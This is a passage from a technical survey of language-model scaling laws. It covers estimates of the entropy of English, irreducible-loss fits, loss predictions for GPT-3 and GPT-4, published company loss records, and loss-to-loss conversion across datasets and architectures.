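| n-gram model | 1.451 | 1.210 |
| PPM-d | 1.442 | 1.302 |

The text has only one entropy, so at least two of these limits include errors that more training text would not remove. The neural network's limit fell to 1.12 bits when its context length was extrapolated as well.

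Even that estimate was probably far too high. The largest model in Greene's 2026 test compressed English news to 0.60 bits per byte, which in English is nearly the same as bits per character. The articles were different, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly half. The extrapolation held the 2018 network's size fixed at 46 million parameters, and the network saw at most 50 characters of context.

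Estimates also depend heavily on the type of text, so English has no single entropy. Hoffmann and colleagues measured Chinchilla's loss at 0.34 bits per byte on computer code, 0.48 on legal texts, 0.67 on web pages and 1.03 on chat logs. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026), Zhong, Sivan and colleagues scored 925 Reddit stories with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 and found a loss of 2.56 nats per token. The loss was lower on children's stories and higher on poetry.

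Zhong and colleagues also tried to derive the figure from the structure of stories. They modeled a text as a tree that splits at random into at most K parts, then splits each part again, down to single tokens. K = 4 best matched how a language model divided the stories, and it gives the random trees an entropy of about 2.5 nats per token, close to the measured 2.56. The match may be partly a coincidence, because a tokenizer with shorter tokens would lower the measured loss per token, but the tree's entropy per token depends only on K.

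### Hilberg's hypothesis

Shannon thought that the uncertainty about the next character was leveling off by about 100 characters of context. In 1990, the German engineer Wolfgang Hilberg argued that Shannon's data fitted a power law with no floor:

F_n = An^(β−1), with β about 0.5

The new information in each character then falls as 1/√n, where n is the context length. The total information in a text therefore grows as the square root of its length, so doubling the length adds only 41%. The total grows without limit, but the average per character, called the entropy rate, tends to zero.

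A more general version adds a constant h, which is the entropy rate:

F_n = An^(β−1) + h

Ren and colleagues fitted this version and got a positive h, but wrote that their results did not rule out zero.

Language models allow tests with much longer contexts. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) measured the loss of four models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters at each position in a text. On web pages and Wikipedia, the loss was still falling at around 10,000 characters of context, while on poetry it seemed to level off. Hilberg's version, in which the loss shrinks as 1/√n, predicts a tenfold drop between 100 and 10,000 characters. The measured loss fell much more slowly, though it could still approach zero under a slower power law.

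The measurements cannot settle whether the loss tends to zero or to a positive limit. In an invented example, the loss is 1 bit per character at a context of 100 characters and 0.63 bits at 10,000. A power law that tends to zero and one that tends to 0.3 bits can both pass through these points, and they differ by only 0.013 bits at 1,000 characters. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) puts the noise in such measurements at about 0.02 bits. Averaging over many positions could reveal a gap smaller than the noise, but only if the true curve follows one of the two formulas exactly.

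The measured loss is also hard to interpret because it is only an upper bound on F_n. If it levels off, the model may be failing to use distant text. Scheibner and colleagues found that models learn to use long contexts more slowly than short ones. A loss that is still falling may level off later, for example once the model has identified the text's topic and style from the early pages and further context helps little.

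### Reading E off a scaling law

The entropy rate is a property of a source of text and assumes unlimited context. A real model has a limited context, so the lowest loss it could reach is the average uncertainty about the next token given at most that much preceding text, measured per token of its own tokenizer. Hoffmann and colleagues defined their irreducible loss this way, with a maximum sequence length. This lowest loss can be well above zero even if the entropy rate is zero, as Hilberg proposed.

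The fitted constant E estimates that limit and can be too high or too low. For the DeepMind runs, Hoffmann's fit gave 1.69 nats per token and the refit in *Chinchilla Scaling* gave 1.82. Liu and Gore, who fixed the exponents in advance, got 1.762 ± 0.003 with a single term for model size and 1.785 ± 0.006 with separate terms for width and depth. Liu and Gore's two values differ by several times their stated errors, which reflect the scatter of the runs but not the choice of formula.

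That choice can matter much more. On Meta's SK-Grid runs, the coupled law of Videau and colleagues lowered the estimate of E from 1.75 to 1.14.

#### Two floors for the same runs

Small runs determine E poorly because their losses are still far above it. The table compares two laws for the lowest loss at each amount of compute C. The first is Liu and Gore's fit to the DeepMind runs, 1.76 + 1,710/C^(1/6). The second, 1.60 + 607/C^0.14, was chosen to stay close to the first over the range of those runs.

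| Compute, operations | Loss with E = 1.76 | Loss with E = 1.60 | Difference, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 2.93 | 2.93 | 0.00 |
| 10^20 | 2.55 | 2.56 | 0.01 |
| 10^21 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 0.00 |
| 10^24 | 1.93 | 1.86 | 0.07 |
| 10^26 | 1.84 | 1.74 | 0.10 |
| 10^28 | 1.80 | 1.67 | 0.12 |

Between 3 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 operations, the laws differ by at most about 0.013 nats. OpenAI's repeated runs in 2020 differed by more than that, and the losses recovered from DeepMind's figure are accurate only to about 0.01.

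The two laws make very different predictions at larger scales. Under the second law, a model needs about 50 times less compute to reach the loss that the first law predicts for 10^26 operations. A loss of 1.75 nats is impossible under the first law, but under the second it takes about 6 × 10^25 operations, less than the largest known training runs use. A developer whose model had reached 1.93 nats could lower its loss by at most another 0.17 nats if E were 1.76, or 0.33 nats if E were 1.60.

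The published fits also agree at small scale and diverge at large scale. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, Hoffmann's unrounded constants and the refit both predict 2.53 nats. For 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, they predict 1.79 and 1.88. The refit matches the runs significantly better, so the runs contain some information about E, but much less about whether the formula still holds with a thousand times more parameters and tokens.

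A large run can show that an estimate of E is too high if the model's loss falls reliably below that estimate on the same text, with the same tokenizer and context length. No single run can show in the same way that an estimate is too low.

### Loss near the limit and ability

A loss close to E does not by itself show what a model can do. The loss is an average over all tokens, and the tokens that require a difficult skill may be rare. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a hard calculation, and a better model raises its probability from 0.1 to 0.9. The average loss falls by only about 0.002 nats, while published estimates of E for the DeepMind runs differ by more than 0.1 nats.

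Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii similarly objected in *Assessing Language Models with Scaling Properties* (2018) that perplexity combines everything a model gets right or wrong into one number, so it cannot show whether the model is weak in syntax, word meanings or connections between distant passages. They also pointed out that nobody knows the lowest possible perplexity for a dataset, so it is hard to say how far a model is from ideal.

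A predictor with the lowest possible expected loss would also reproduce people's mistakes. If half the writers in some context give a wrong date, a model minimizes its expected loss by giving the wrong date a probability of one half, even if it could work out the right one.

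## Predictions of large training runs and the loss records of AI companies

A scaling law fitted to small models predicts the loss of a large one before anyone trains it. AI companies have made these predictions for some of their best-known models. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also published the losses their models had reached over several years. The predictions test the scaling law because they can turn out to be wrong. The record of past losses is a much weaker test, because compute, data and training methods all changed from one model to the next.

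### GPT-3 and the 2020 laws

OpenAI published its first scaling laws in January 2020 and GPT-3 four months later. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters for *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They reported that the loss followed the earlier trend for another two orders of magnitude in compute, with only small deviations. Training the largest model took 3,640 petaflop-days, or 3.1 × 10^23 operations.

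The line in their graph is L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048), with C in petaflop-days, which gives a loss of 1.73 nats for the largest model. Henighan and colleagues published the same law later that year as a fit to the GPT-3 models, so it is not an independent forecast of those models' loss. The laws from January are a fairer test of prediction.

| Law from January 2020 | Loss for the largest GPT-3 model, nats |
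|---|---|
| Compute, adjusted for batch size | 1.78 |
| Compute, unadjusted | 1.61 |
| Model size, with ample text and training | 1.60 |

The adjusted law, which Kaplan and colleagues had recommended for predictions, gave a loss about 3% too high, while the unadjusted law gave one 7% too low. GPT-3 could not have reached the loss in the last row, because it trained on only 300 billion tokens and was far from convergence. The comparison is rough, since GPT-3 used different text and a longer context. Because the exponents are so small, a 3% error is nearly as large as the effect of doubling the compute.

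### GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a prediction with a constant for the floor:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here b is negative. OpenAI fitted the three constants to smaller models trained with the same methods, each using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It measured loss on code from its internal codebase, which was not in the training data. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the GPT-4 run began, without using any partial results, and the final loss fell very close to the curve.

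This is a difficult extrapolation. With an exponent of 0.15, a 10,000-fold increase in compute removes 75% of the reducible loss, so an error in the estimated floor has a large effect on the prediction. Laws with different floors can agree on the small runs and diverge at larger scale, so an accurate prediction at 10,000 times the compute could rule some of them out. But OpenAI did not publish the constants, the compute or the prediction error, so outsiders cannot use the GPT-4 result this way.

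DeepSeek made a similar prediction in *DeepSeek LLM* (2024). It extrapolated a loss curve to about 1,000 times as much compute, and the losses of its 7-billion- and 67-billion-parameter models were close to the curve.

Published successes may be a biased sample because a company can choose which predictions to report. Engineers may also respond to a missed prediction by finding and fixing a fault in the run, as the Baidu team did in 2017 when the loss of large models drifted above the predicted curve. Choshen and colleagues applied one method to hundreds of existing models and found larger prediction errors than these reports suggest, though inconsistent training within model families explains part of the difference.

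### Predictions that outsiders can check

Since 2025, several groups have released enough losses for others to repeat their predictions. When Meta's researchers tested StepFun's formula on mostly the same large runs, they found an average error almost five times the one StepFun had reported. OpenAI did not release enough losses for anyone to check its GPT-4 prediction in this way.

Meta's own tests in 2026 used held-out runs, but the researchers could compare several formulas on those runs before publishing, so a low error is weaker evidence than it would be for a prediction fixed in advance. The Marin project's Delphi runs allow a cleaner test, because anyone can fit a law to the smaller budgets and predict the loss at 10^23 operations. That is a third of GPT-3's compute and about 5,000 times less than the largest known training run, so the best-documented tests still cover much smaller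 training runs than those used for the models people use.

### Predicting the whole loss curve

All these predictions concern the loss at the end of training, and predicting the loss at every step takes a different formula. Bu and colleagues point out in *Universal scaling law* that the common compute law applies to a fixed number of tokens per parameter. During a single run that number keeps rising, because the model processes more text while staying the same size. The learning rate also changes, and lowering it makes the loss drop quickly.

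Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, proposed a formula for the loss after s steps:

L(s) = L₀ + A × S₁^(−α) − G × S₂

S₁ is the sum of the learning rates over all the steps so far, S₂ grows with a short delay when the learning rate falls, and L₀, A, α and G are fitted constants. At a constant learning rate, S₂ is zero and S₁ is proportional to the number of steps, so the loss follows a power law plus a floor. When the learning rate decays, S₂ lowers the loss further. A loss from the middle of a long run is therefore higher than the final loss of a shorter run ending at the same step. Hoffmann and colleagues avoided this problem by using only final losses.

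Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025) replaced the last term with additional power laws in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*. They fitted the formula to the loss curves from a few schedules, then predicted the curves for schedules with other shapes and lengths. They also searched for the schedule with the lowest predicted final loss, and it performed better than the widely used cosine schedule. This is stronger evidence for the formula than a close fit, because such a search tends to exploit any error in it.

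Both formulas predict how a model will respond to a new schedule. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained models of different sizes, each for its compute-optimal length. At each point in a run, they divided the compute used so far by the run's total and the reducible loss by its final value. The rescaled loss curves were nearly identical across model sizes.

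The additive law gives a simple reason. Along the compute frontier, the model-size term makes up a fixed share β/(α+β) of the reducible loss, and the data term makes up the rest. After a fraction x of the tokens, the data term is x^(−β) times its final value, so

(L(x) − E) / (L(1) − E) = [β + αx^(−β)] / (α + β)

The right side of the equation contains neither N nor D, so with the refitted exponents for the DeepMind runs, every model's reducible loss halfway through training would be 14% above its final value. Real losses are higher at that point because the learning rate has not yet decayed, but models trained with the same learning-rate schedule can still follow the same curve.

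In *Scaling with Collapse*, Bergsma and colleagues (2025) at the chip company Cerebras found the same pattern in a practical family of models. The curves coincided only when settings such as the learning rate and batch size suited the amount of data. A run that leaves the shared curve is therefore a sign of trouble, which engineers can notice long before the run ends. Because the rescaling uses the final loss, developers still need an ordinary scaling law to predict that loss.

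### The loss records of OpenAI and Anthropic

On November 22, 2026, Pachocki published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models, meaning the models as they were after pretraining. OpenAI measured this loss on held-out code from its own codebase. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models.

Two days later, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, published an analysis of the 13 models, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted loss against release date with two straight lines that meet at a break. The lines fit best with the break in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast. They left an unreleased internal model out of the fit.

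The ratio of seven is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR later gave a range of four to ten, depending on how the trend is fitted. The fit has four free numbers (a starting level, two slopes and the date of the break) for at most 13 data points, and only nine months of data follow the break.

The loss also fell unevenly before 2026. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 had only a slightly lower loss than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, had a lower loss than GPT-5.2 and was close to the later GPT-5.5.

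Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on December 4. It runs from Claude 1 to the company's latest internal models, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. OpenAI and Anthropic each measured loss on their own data and in their own units, so their values cannot be compared directly. Changing the unit also rescales the slope, but it doesn't change the ratio of two slopes on the same curve, so we can still ask whether each company's loss fell faster in 2026. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's did, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This is partly because Anthropic's loss had continued to fall before 2026, while OpenAI's was relatively flat.

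### Why a date is not a measure of scale

The scaling laws describe how loss depends on model size, data and compute. The horizontal axis of these records is the date. To connect the two, write the frontier law as

L = E + a(fC)^(−γ)

C is the compute and f is the efficiency of the training methods, relative to some reference recipe. If f doubles, the developer needs half as much compute for the same loss. The product fC is often called effective compute. If it grows at a continuous rate g per year, the loss falls each year by

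−dL/dt = γg(L − E)

A steeper line on OpenAI's chart can therefore mean that effective compute grew faster while the power law stayed the same. How much faster depends on the floor, which OpenAI has not published. The table gives the growth in effective compute that would produce METR's two slopes, assuming a loss of 0.90 at the break and γ = 0.15.

| Assumed floor E | Yearly growth before the break | Yearly growth after the break |
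|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 5.7 times |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 13 times |
| 0.7 | 2.1 times | 180 times |

The last figure is implausibly high, but the first two rows alone show that the record fits a wide range of histories. Nobody can use the record to estimate γ, or to check whether the loss follows a power law, without knowing f and C for each model.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, explains the break by arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When OpenAI solved the problem in early 2026, gw argues, it could apply two years of research and a large stock of unused computing power within a few months. gw does not claim that this is certain, but considers it the default explanation unless a better one is found. If it is right, the 2026 slope includes a one-time catch-up and is a poor basis for predicting later years.

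Release date is also a poor substitute for compute at Anthropic. Faisal reports that Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, that figure includes reinforcement learning, though a commenter there replied that Anthropic's largest models may have used more. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, so some newer models used less compute than an older one.

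Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. That chart would help, but it would still mix the effects of scale and method. If methods became three times as efficient with each tenfold increase in compute, the reducible loss of successive models would fall as C^(−0.22), even if it fell only as C^(−0.15) with a fixed method. Testing the power law requires models trained with one recipe at several amounts of compute, as in the GPT-4 prediction.

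### How new methods move the curve

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured the effect of changing the training method. They define a gain f(C) such that the new method needs C/f(C) operations to reach the loss the old one reaches with C. If f is the same at every scale, the loss curve shifts along the compute axis, which leaves the exponent unchanged and multiplies the coefficient by f^(−γ). With γ = 0.15, a method that halves the compute needed lowers the reducible loss by 10%.

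They trained transformers with about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters in two versions. One was modern, and the other lacked four improvements made since 2017, including changes to the activation function and to how the network represents word order. The two versions had nearly identical exponents, so these improvements mainly shifted the curve. Most of the individual changes they tested saved less than half the compute.

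The switch from LSTMs to transformers, by contrast, changed the scaling exponent. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5, so the gap widens with scale. Hestness and colleagues at Baidu could not have seen this because they had compared only recurrent networks. However, the evidence comes from very small models, and the LSTMs had a single layer. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to a gap of 77 times at 2017 levels of compute, which is less certain than the measured figures.

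Separate gains also did not multiply. The product of the individual improvements, including the switch from LSTMs, was 21.7, but the measured improvement from all of them together was only 7.9. A developer who multiplies the published savings from many methods will therefore overestimate how far the curve has moved.

Some methods improve efficiency more at larger scales, which makes it harder to divide progress between compute and methods. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. A company that adopted this design and then increased its compute would become more efficient for years without inventing anything else. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that two changes of this kind, the move to transformers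 and the better split between model size and data, account for 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. The compute of notable models grew about fourfold a year over the same period, so some of the progress that earlier studies attributed to the passage of time may have come from increased compute.

### Doubts about the OpenAI measurements

OpenAI moved to a new tokenizer with GPT-4o in 2024, and Don't Worry About the Vase warns that the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokens held 5% more code on average, an equally good model would have a loss about 0.045 nats higher, equal to two years of progress at the pre-2026 rate. The flat stretch between GPT-4 and GPT-4o could therefore hide a real improvement. The new tokenizer came too early to explain the break in 2026, unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again. Reporting the losses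 in bits per byte would remove the uncertainty about tokenizers.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the shape of the chart is an artifact of the measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out dataset is small. A small sample is less of a problem for comparing models than for measuring a single loss, because every model predicts the same code. If the sample happens to be easy, it is easy for all of them, and much of the error cancels when one loss is subtracted from another. The error would not cancel if the sample were dominated by a kind of code that newer models have learned especially well. Anthropic's record, which uses different data, shows weaker acceleration, and this is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

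Ord also objected that recent models train on more code, which could lower their loss on code without making them better predictors of other text. Ivanov tested whether the choice of text matters, using 19 open-weight reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured the log-perplexity of their base models on web text, code and a mixture of other data, all from after the models' training cutoffs. The losses on the three kinds of text were strongly correlated.

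The test was also meant to find out how much models improve at the same loss. Ivanov predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, from its base model's loss and its release date. At a fixed loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the yearly gain of 13.3 points for the best open-weight models. Measuring the loss on code instead of web text hardly changed this result.

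This only partly answers Ord's objection. The models in the test differ greatly in size, and a much larger model will usually predict both code and web text better, so a strong correlation is likely. Within one company's series of models, a moderate shift toward code could still steepen the curve. Researchers could check this more directly if OpenAI published its models' losses on ordinary text.

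### Loss and ability after pretraining

Equal losses can hide large differences in ability. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, Faisal reports, these OpenAI models scored as follows:

| Model | Loss of the base model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Much of the improvement from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning, which the base model's loss does not measure. Conversely, the loss of OpenAI's models fell faster in 2026, but the capability indices of Epoch AI and METR do not show a matching acceleration. According to Techkoll, METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Improvements in this ability could have raised scores before 2026 while the loss barely changed.

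Pachocki proposes that companies agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarizes Kaplan's three reservations: loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, companies could shift the figure by changing their training or test format, and a limit could push them toward more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) favor such a limit as one measure among several, but warn that companies would accumulate unused algorithmic advances that could cause a sudden jump if the limit were lifted.

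## Experiments on how loss carries over between data distributions

OpenAI measured loss only on code, and critics doubted that other text would show the same results. The same doubt applies to any scaling law, because each one describes models trained on one kind of text and tested on one kind. If the losses on different kinds of text are related in a simple way, a developer can measure one and calculate the others.

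### Parallel losses in the 2020 experiments

Kaplan and colleagues also measured the loss on other text, including Wikipedia, Common Crawl and two collections of books. On each, the loss followed a power law in model size with nearly the same exponent as on WebText2, and its gap from the WebText2 loss grew only very slowly with model size.

A constant gap and equal exponents cannot both be exactly right. If the loss on WebText2 falls from 4.0 nats at a million parameters to 2.3 nats at 1.5 billion, and the loss on books is always 0.3 nats higher, the exponents are 0.076 for WebText2 and 0.069 for books. That difference is hard to see on a graph, so "parallel" is a fair description over this range, but it does not establish what happens at much lower losses.

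Kaplan and colleagues also compared fully trained models of various sizes with one large model at successive points in its training. Models with the same loss on WebText2 had about the same loss on the other text too, whether they were small and fully trained or large and partly trained. The number of layers made no difference either.

### Converting one loss into another

Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, looked for a formula that relates losses on very different texts. They found that a shifted power law fits well:

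L₁ ≈ K(L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁

L₀ is the known loss and L₁ is the loss to be predicted. E₀ and E₁ are the irreducible losses from scaling laws fitted to each loss, so only K and κ remain to be estimated. The formula has three versions.

| Version | Known loss | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Train-to-train | Model trained and tested on text A | Another model, trained and tested on text B |
| Train-to-test | Model trained and tested on text A | The same model, tested on text B |
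| Test-to-test | Model trained on text A, tested on text C | Another model, trained on text B, tested on text C |

When the formula compares two models, both have the same number of parameters and training tokens. In the train-to-test version, E₁ is the lowest loss on text B that a model trained only on text A could reach.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues ran their experiments on six training collections. FineWeb is web text, and FineWeb-Edu is a selection of its more educational pages. SlimPajama and the SmolLM Corpus are mixtures, ProofPile 2 is mathematical and scientific text, and StarCoder is code. For each collection, they trained 88 models with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters, using 2 × 10^17 to 4.8 × 10^19 operations. They matched the learning-rate schedule to each run and used only final losses. To test extrapolation, they also trained a 3.3-billion-parameter model on each collection,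 using 10^21 operations, about 20 times the largest budget in the fit.

#### A worked conversion

For FineWeb-Edu and StarCoder, the published constants are K = 0.63, κ = 1.10, E₀ = 1.97 and E₁ = 0.85. If a model trained on FineWeb-Edu reaches a loss of 3.0 nats, subtracting E₀ leaves a reducible loss of 1.03, and 0.63 × 1.03^1.10 is 0.65. Adding E₁, the irreducible loss on code, gives a predicted loss of 1.50 nats on code for a model of the same size trained on the same amount of code. The table repeats the calculation for other collections and for a FineWeb-Edu loss of 2.5.

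| Target text | K | κ | E₁ | Loss when FineWeb-Edu is 3.0 | Loss when FineWeb-Edu is 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 1.01 | 1.00 | 2.17 | 3.21 | 2.71 |
| SlimPajama | 1.05 | 0.97 | 1.97 | 3.05 | 2.54 |
| SmolLM Corpus | 1.07 | 1.01 | 1.53 | 2.63 | 2.09 |
| ProofPile 2 | 0.60 | 1.07 | 1.32 | 1.94 | 1.62 |
| StarCoder | 0.63 | 1.10 | 0.85 | 1.50 | 1.16 |

On the web texts and mixtures, the loss falls by about as much as on FineWeb-Edu, so the gap between them stays nearly constant, as Kaplan found. On mathematics and code, it falls by only about two thirds as much.

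The constants also show how the scaling laws differ. If the reducible loss on text A falls with compute as aC^(−γ), then by the formula the reducible loss on text B is K × a^κ × C^(−κγ), so κ multiplies the exponent and K changes only the coefficient. Across all pairs of collections, K ranged from 0.55 to 1.72 and κ only from 0.88 to 1.13. The exponents therefore differ by at most about 13%, even between code and general text. Ardalani and colleagues found a spread at least as large among frontier exponents for filtered web text. Both constants depend on the estimated floors, so an error in E₀ or E₁ can look like a change in exponent.

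#### The same best model size for every text

The train-to-train formula implies that, at a given N and D, a lower loss on text A always means a lower loss on text B. The split between model size and data that is best for one must therefore be best for the other.

Scaling laws fitted separately to each of the six collections give similar best model sizes, about 1.1 to 1.2 billion parameters at 10^20 operations using their published constants. Additive laws fitted to the same runs give a wider range, from about 0.8 billion for code and mathematics to 1.3 billion for FineWeb-Edu, so the result depends partly on the formula.

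Brandfonbrener and colleagues could not use the additive law for their conversions, because raising A/N^α + B/D^β to the power κ does not give another sum of two power laws unless κ is 1. They instead added an irreducible loss to Kaplan's 2020 joint law, which keeps its form after conversion. The coupled law that Videau and colleagues proposed in 2026 also keeps its form, because its outer exponent k becomes kκ.

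#### How well the conversions predict

A developer who has a scaling law for one dataset can use the formula to get one for another dataset with fewer runs. Brandfonbrener and colleagues fitted the formula with only eight runs on the new dataset, then used it to translate the old law. The translated laws explained 98.6% to 99.1% of the variance in all 88 runs on the new dataset, almost as much as laws fitted to all 88. Laws fitted directly to the eight runs explained 45% to 97.5%. This comparison mostly tests predictions at the scale of the small runs, not extrapolation to larger ones.

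In a harder test, they predicted the loss that a 3.3-billion-parameter model trained on a new dataset would have on the correct answers to multiple-choice questions. HellaSwag involves choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, ARC-Easy has school science questions, and MMLU has exam questions in many subjects. The table gives the average relative error in percent, with FineWeb-Edu as the known dataset.

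| Questions | Converted from training loss | Converted from test loss | Fit to compute | Joint law | Same loss as on known text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 9.2 |
| ARC-Easy | 10.2 | 17.6 | 14.3 | 16.8 | 24.8 |
| MMLU, humanities | 2.8 | 23.1 | 4.4 | 4.7 | 11.0 |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | 6.4 | 6.4 | 5.9 | 7.6 | 11.5 |

Converting from the training loss was best or close to best on every set of questions. The conversions had an advantage because they used the loss of a large model already trained on FineWeb-Edu, while the two fits in the middle columns used only small runs on the new text. Test losses are noisier than training losses, which probably explains the 23.1% error.

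Equal drops in training loss can lower the loss on questions by very different amounts. For models trained on FineWeb-Edu, κ is 0.36 for ARC-Easy, with K = 4.68 and E₁ = 0.07. Lowering the training loss from 3.0 to 2.5 nats lowers the loss on correct answers from 4.80 to 3.79, and lowering it further to 2.1 brings the loss on correct answers to 2.32. Because the curve steepens as training loss approaches the floor E₀, a small error in E₀ greatly affects predictions there. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suspect that errors in the floors cause most of their poor fits.

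As models trained on text with little code got better at predicting English, their loss on code fell by less and less. Their extrapolated minimum loss on code was well above that of models trained on code. Even for similar mixtures, such as SlimPajama and the SmolLM Corpus, training on one did not give the best possible loss on the other.

#### Predicting the change from the data

Han, Saria and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Scaling Laws*, try to predict how a law changes from how much information a change to the data destroys. They define ρ as the share of the input's information about the target that survives. Re-encoding data in a reversible way leaves ρ at 1, and they argue that the exponents and the irreducible loss then stay the same. For irreversible changes they propose

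L = E + A/N^α + (B/D^β) × ρ^(−ν) + c(1 − ρ)^μ

where ν, c and μ are further constants. Lost information makes each training token less useful and also raises the floor, so more data cannot make up for it. They report recovering data exponents to within 3% across types of change, and they use a law from general text to predict the scaling of models trained on health records.

That last step assumes that moving from general text to health records resembles a known transformation, and this assumption is much less secure than the argument about re-encoding. The language experiments are also hard to interpret, because they destroyed information by merging tokens, and the resulting smaller vocabulary is easier to predict, which lowers the loss.

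### What moves the curve

Brandfonbrener and colleagues used one architecture and one training recipe. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues tested what happens when these change, using more than 6,000 saved models. They changed one feature at a time, retrained, and checked whether the new models fell on the old loss-to-loss curve.

The main architectural comparison was between Llama, a transformer, and Mamba, a state-space model, which carries a compressed summary of the text forward instead of looking back at each earlier token. The table shows models with about 420 million parameters after roughly 8 billion training tokens. This version of the Pile excludes copyrighted material, and C4 is a collection of web text.

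| Training text | Model | Loss on FineWeb-Edu | Loss on the Pile | Average loss on test answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 4.02 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 3.89 | 4.04 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.32 | 2.75 | 4.70 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.32 | 2.75 | 4.68 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.31 | 4.13 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.29 | 4.05 | 4.78 |

Switching the training text from FineWeb-Edu to the Pile lowers the loss on the Pile by more than 1.1 nats, while switching the architecture changes it by at most 0.13. The architecture still seems to have a small effect, since Mamba predicted the Pile slightly worse than Llama whenever it had trained on other text. The same was true of a pair of models with about 365 million parameters.

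Changing the model size, the context length (from 1,024 to 3,076 tokens), the learning rate (by a factor of ten), the learning rate schedule or the weight decay had no visible effect on the curve. One group of public models departed from it. Unlike the researchers' own models, these used the same embedding table for input and output tokens, but nobody has tested whether this was the cause.

*LLMs on the Line* had weaker evidence on optimizers. Most of its runs with Adam failed to converge, so it compared settings of AdamW, a variant of Adam. *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining* (2026) partly fills this gap by comparing Adam with five other optimizers, using the same initial parameters and stream of data. It found strong linear correlations between their losses on held-out text after 10,000 steps.

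*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found a similar pattern across different ways of stretching a limited supply of text. Whatever the method and model size, the loss on correct answers followed a single curve when plotted against the held-out loss in bits per byte. But *Nexus* (2026) describes a training method that improves results on other tasks while leaving the pretraining loss almost unchanged, in models with 130 million to 2.3 billion parameters. The shared curve therefore holds for common training methods, but not for every possible method.

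Accuracy on benchmarks is less regular than loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) found that a linear law fitted closely in only 39% of cases. But *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) predicted accuracy fairly well directly from compute.

### Gaps between subjects and varieties of English

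An average over a large test set can hide differences in how quickly loss falls on different groups of texts. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) measured such differences in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, using 255 transformers trained at fixed compute budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 operations. They trained 85 on each of three collections: CommonPile (openly licensed text), DCLM (filtered web text) and Nemotron-CC (web text combined with machine-written paraphrases). At each budget they used the model size with the lowest loss.

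They then divided the loss on one group of texts by the loss on a reference group:

G(C) = L_group / L_reference = gC^Δ

If both losses are power laws without a constant, Δ is the reference exponent minus the group's exponent. A negative Δ means the group improves faster and the gap closes.

#### Subjects

The gaps between subjects on MMLU questions mostly closed. The table shows how far each group of subjects was behind science and mathematics at 10^18 and 10^20 operations.

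| Training text | Humanities | Social sciences | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
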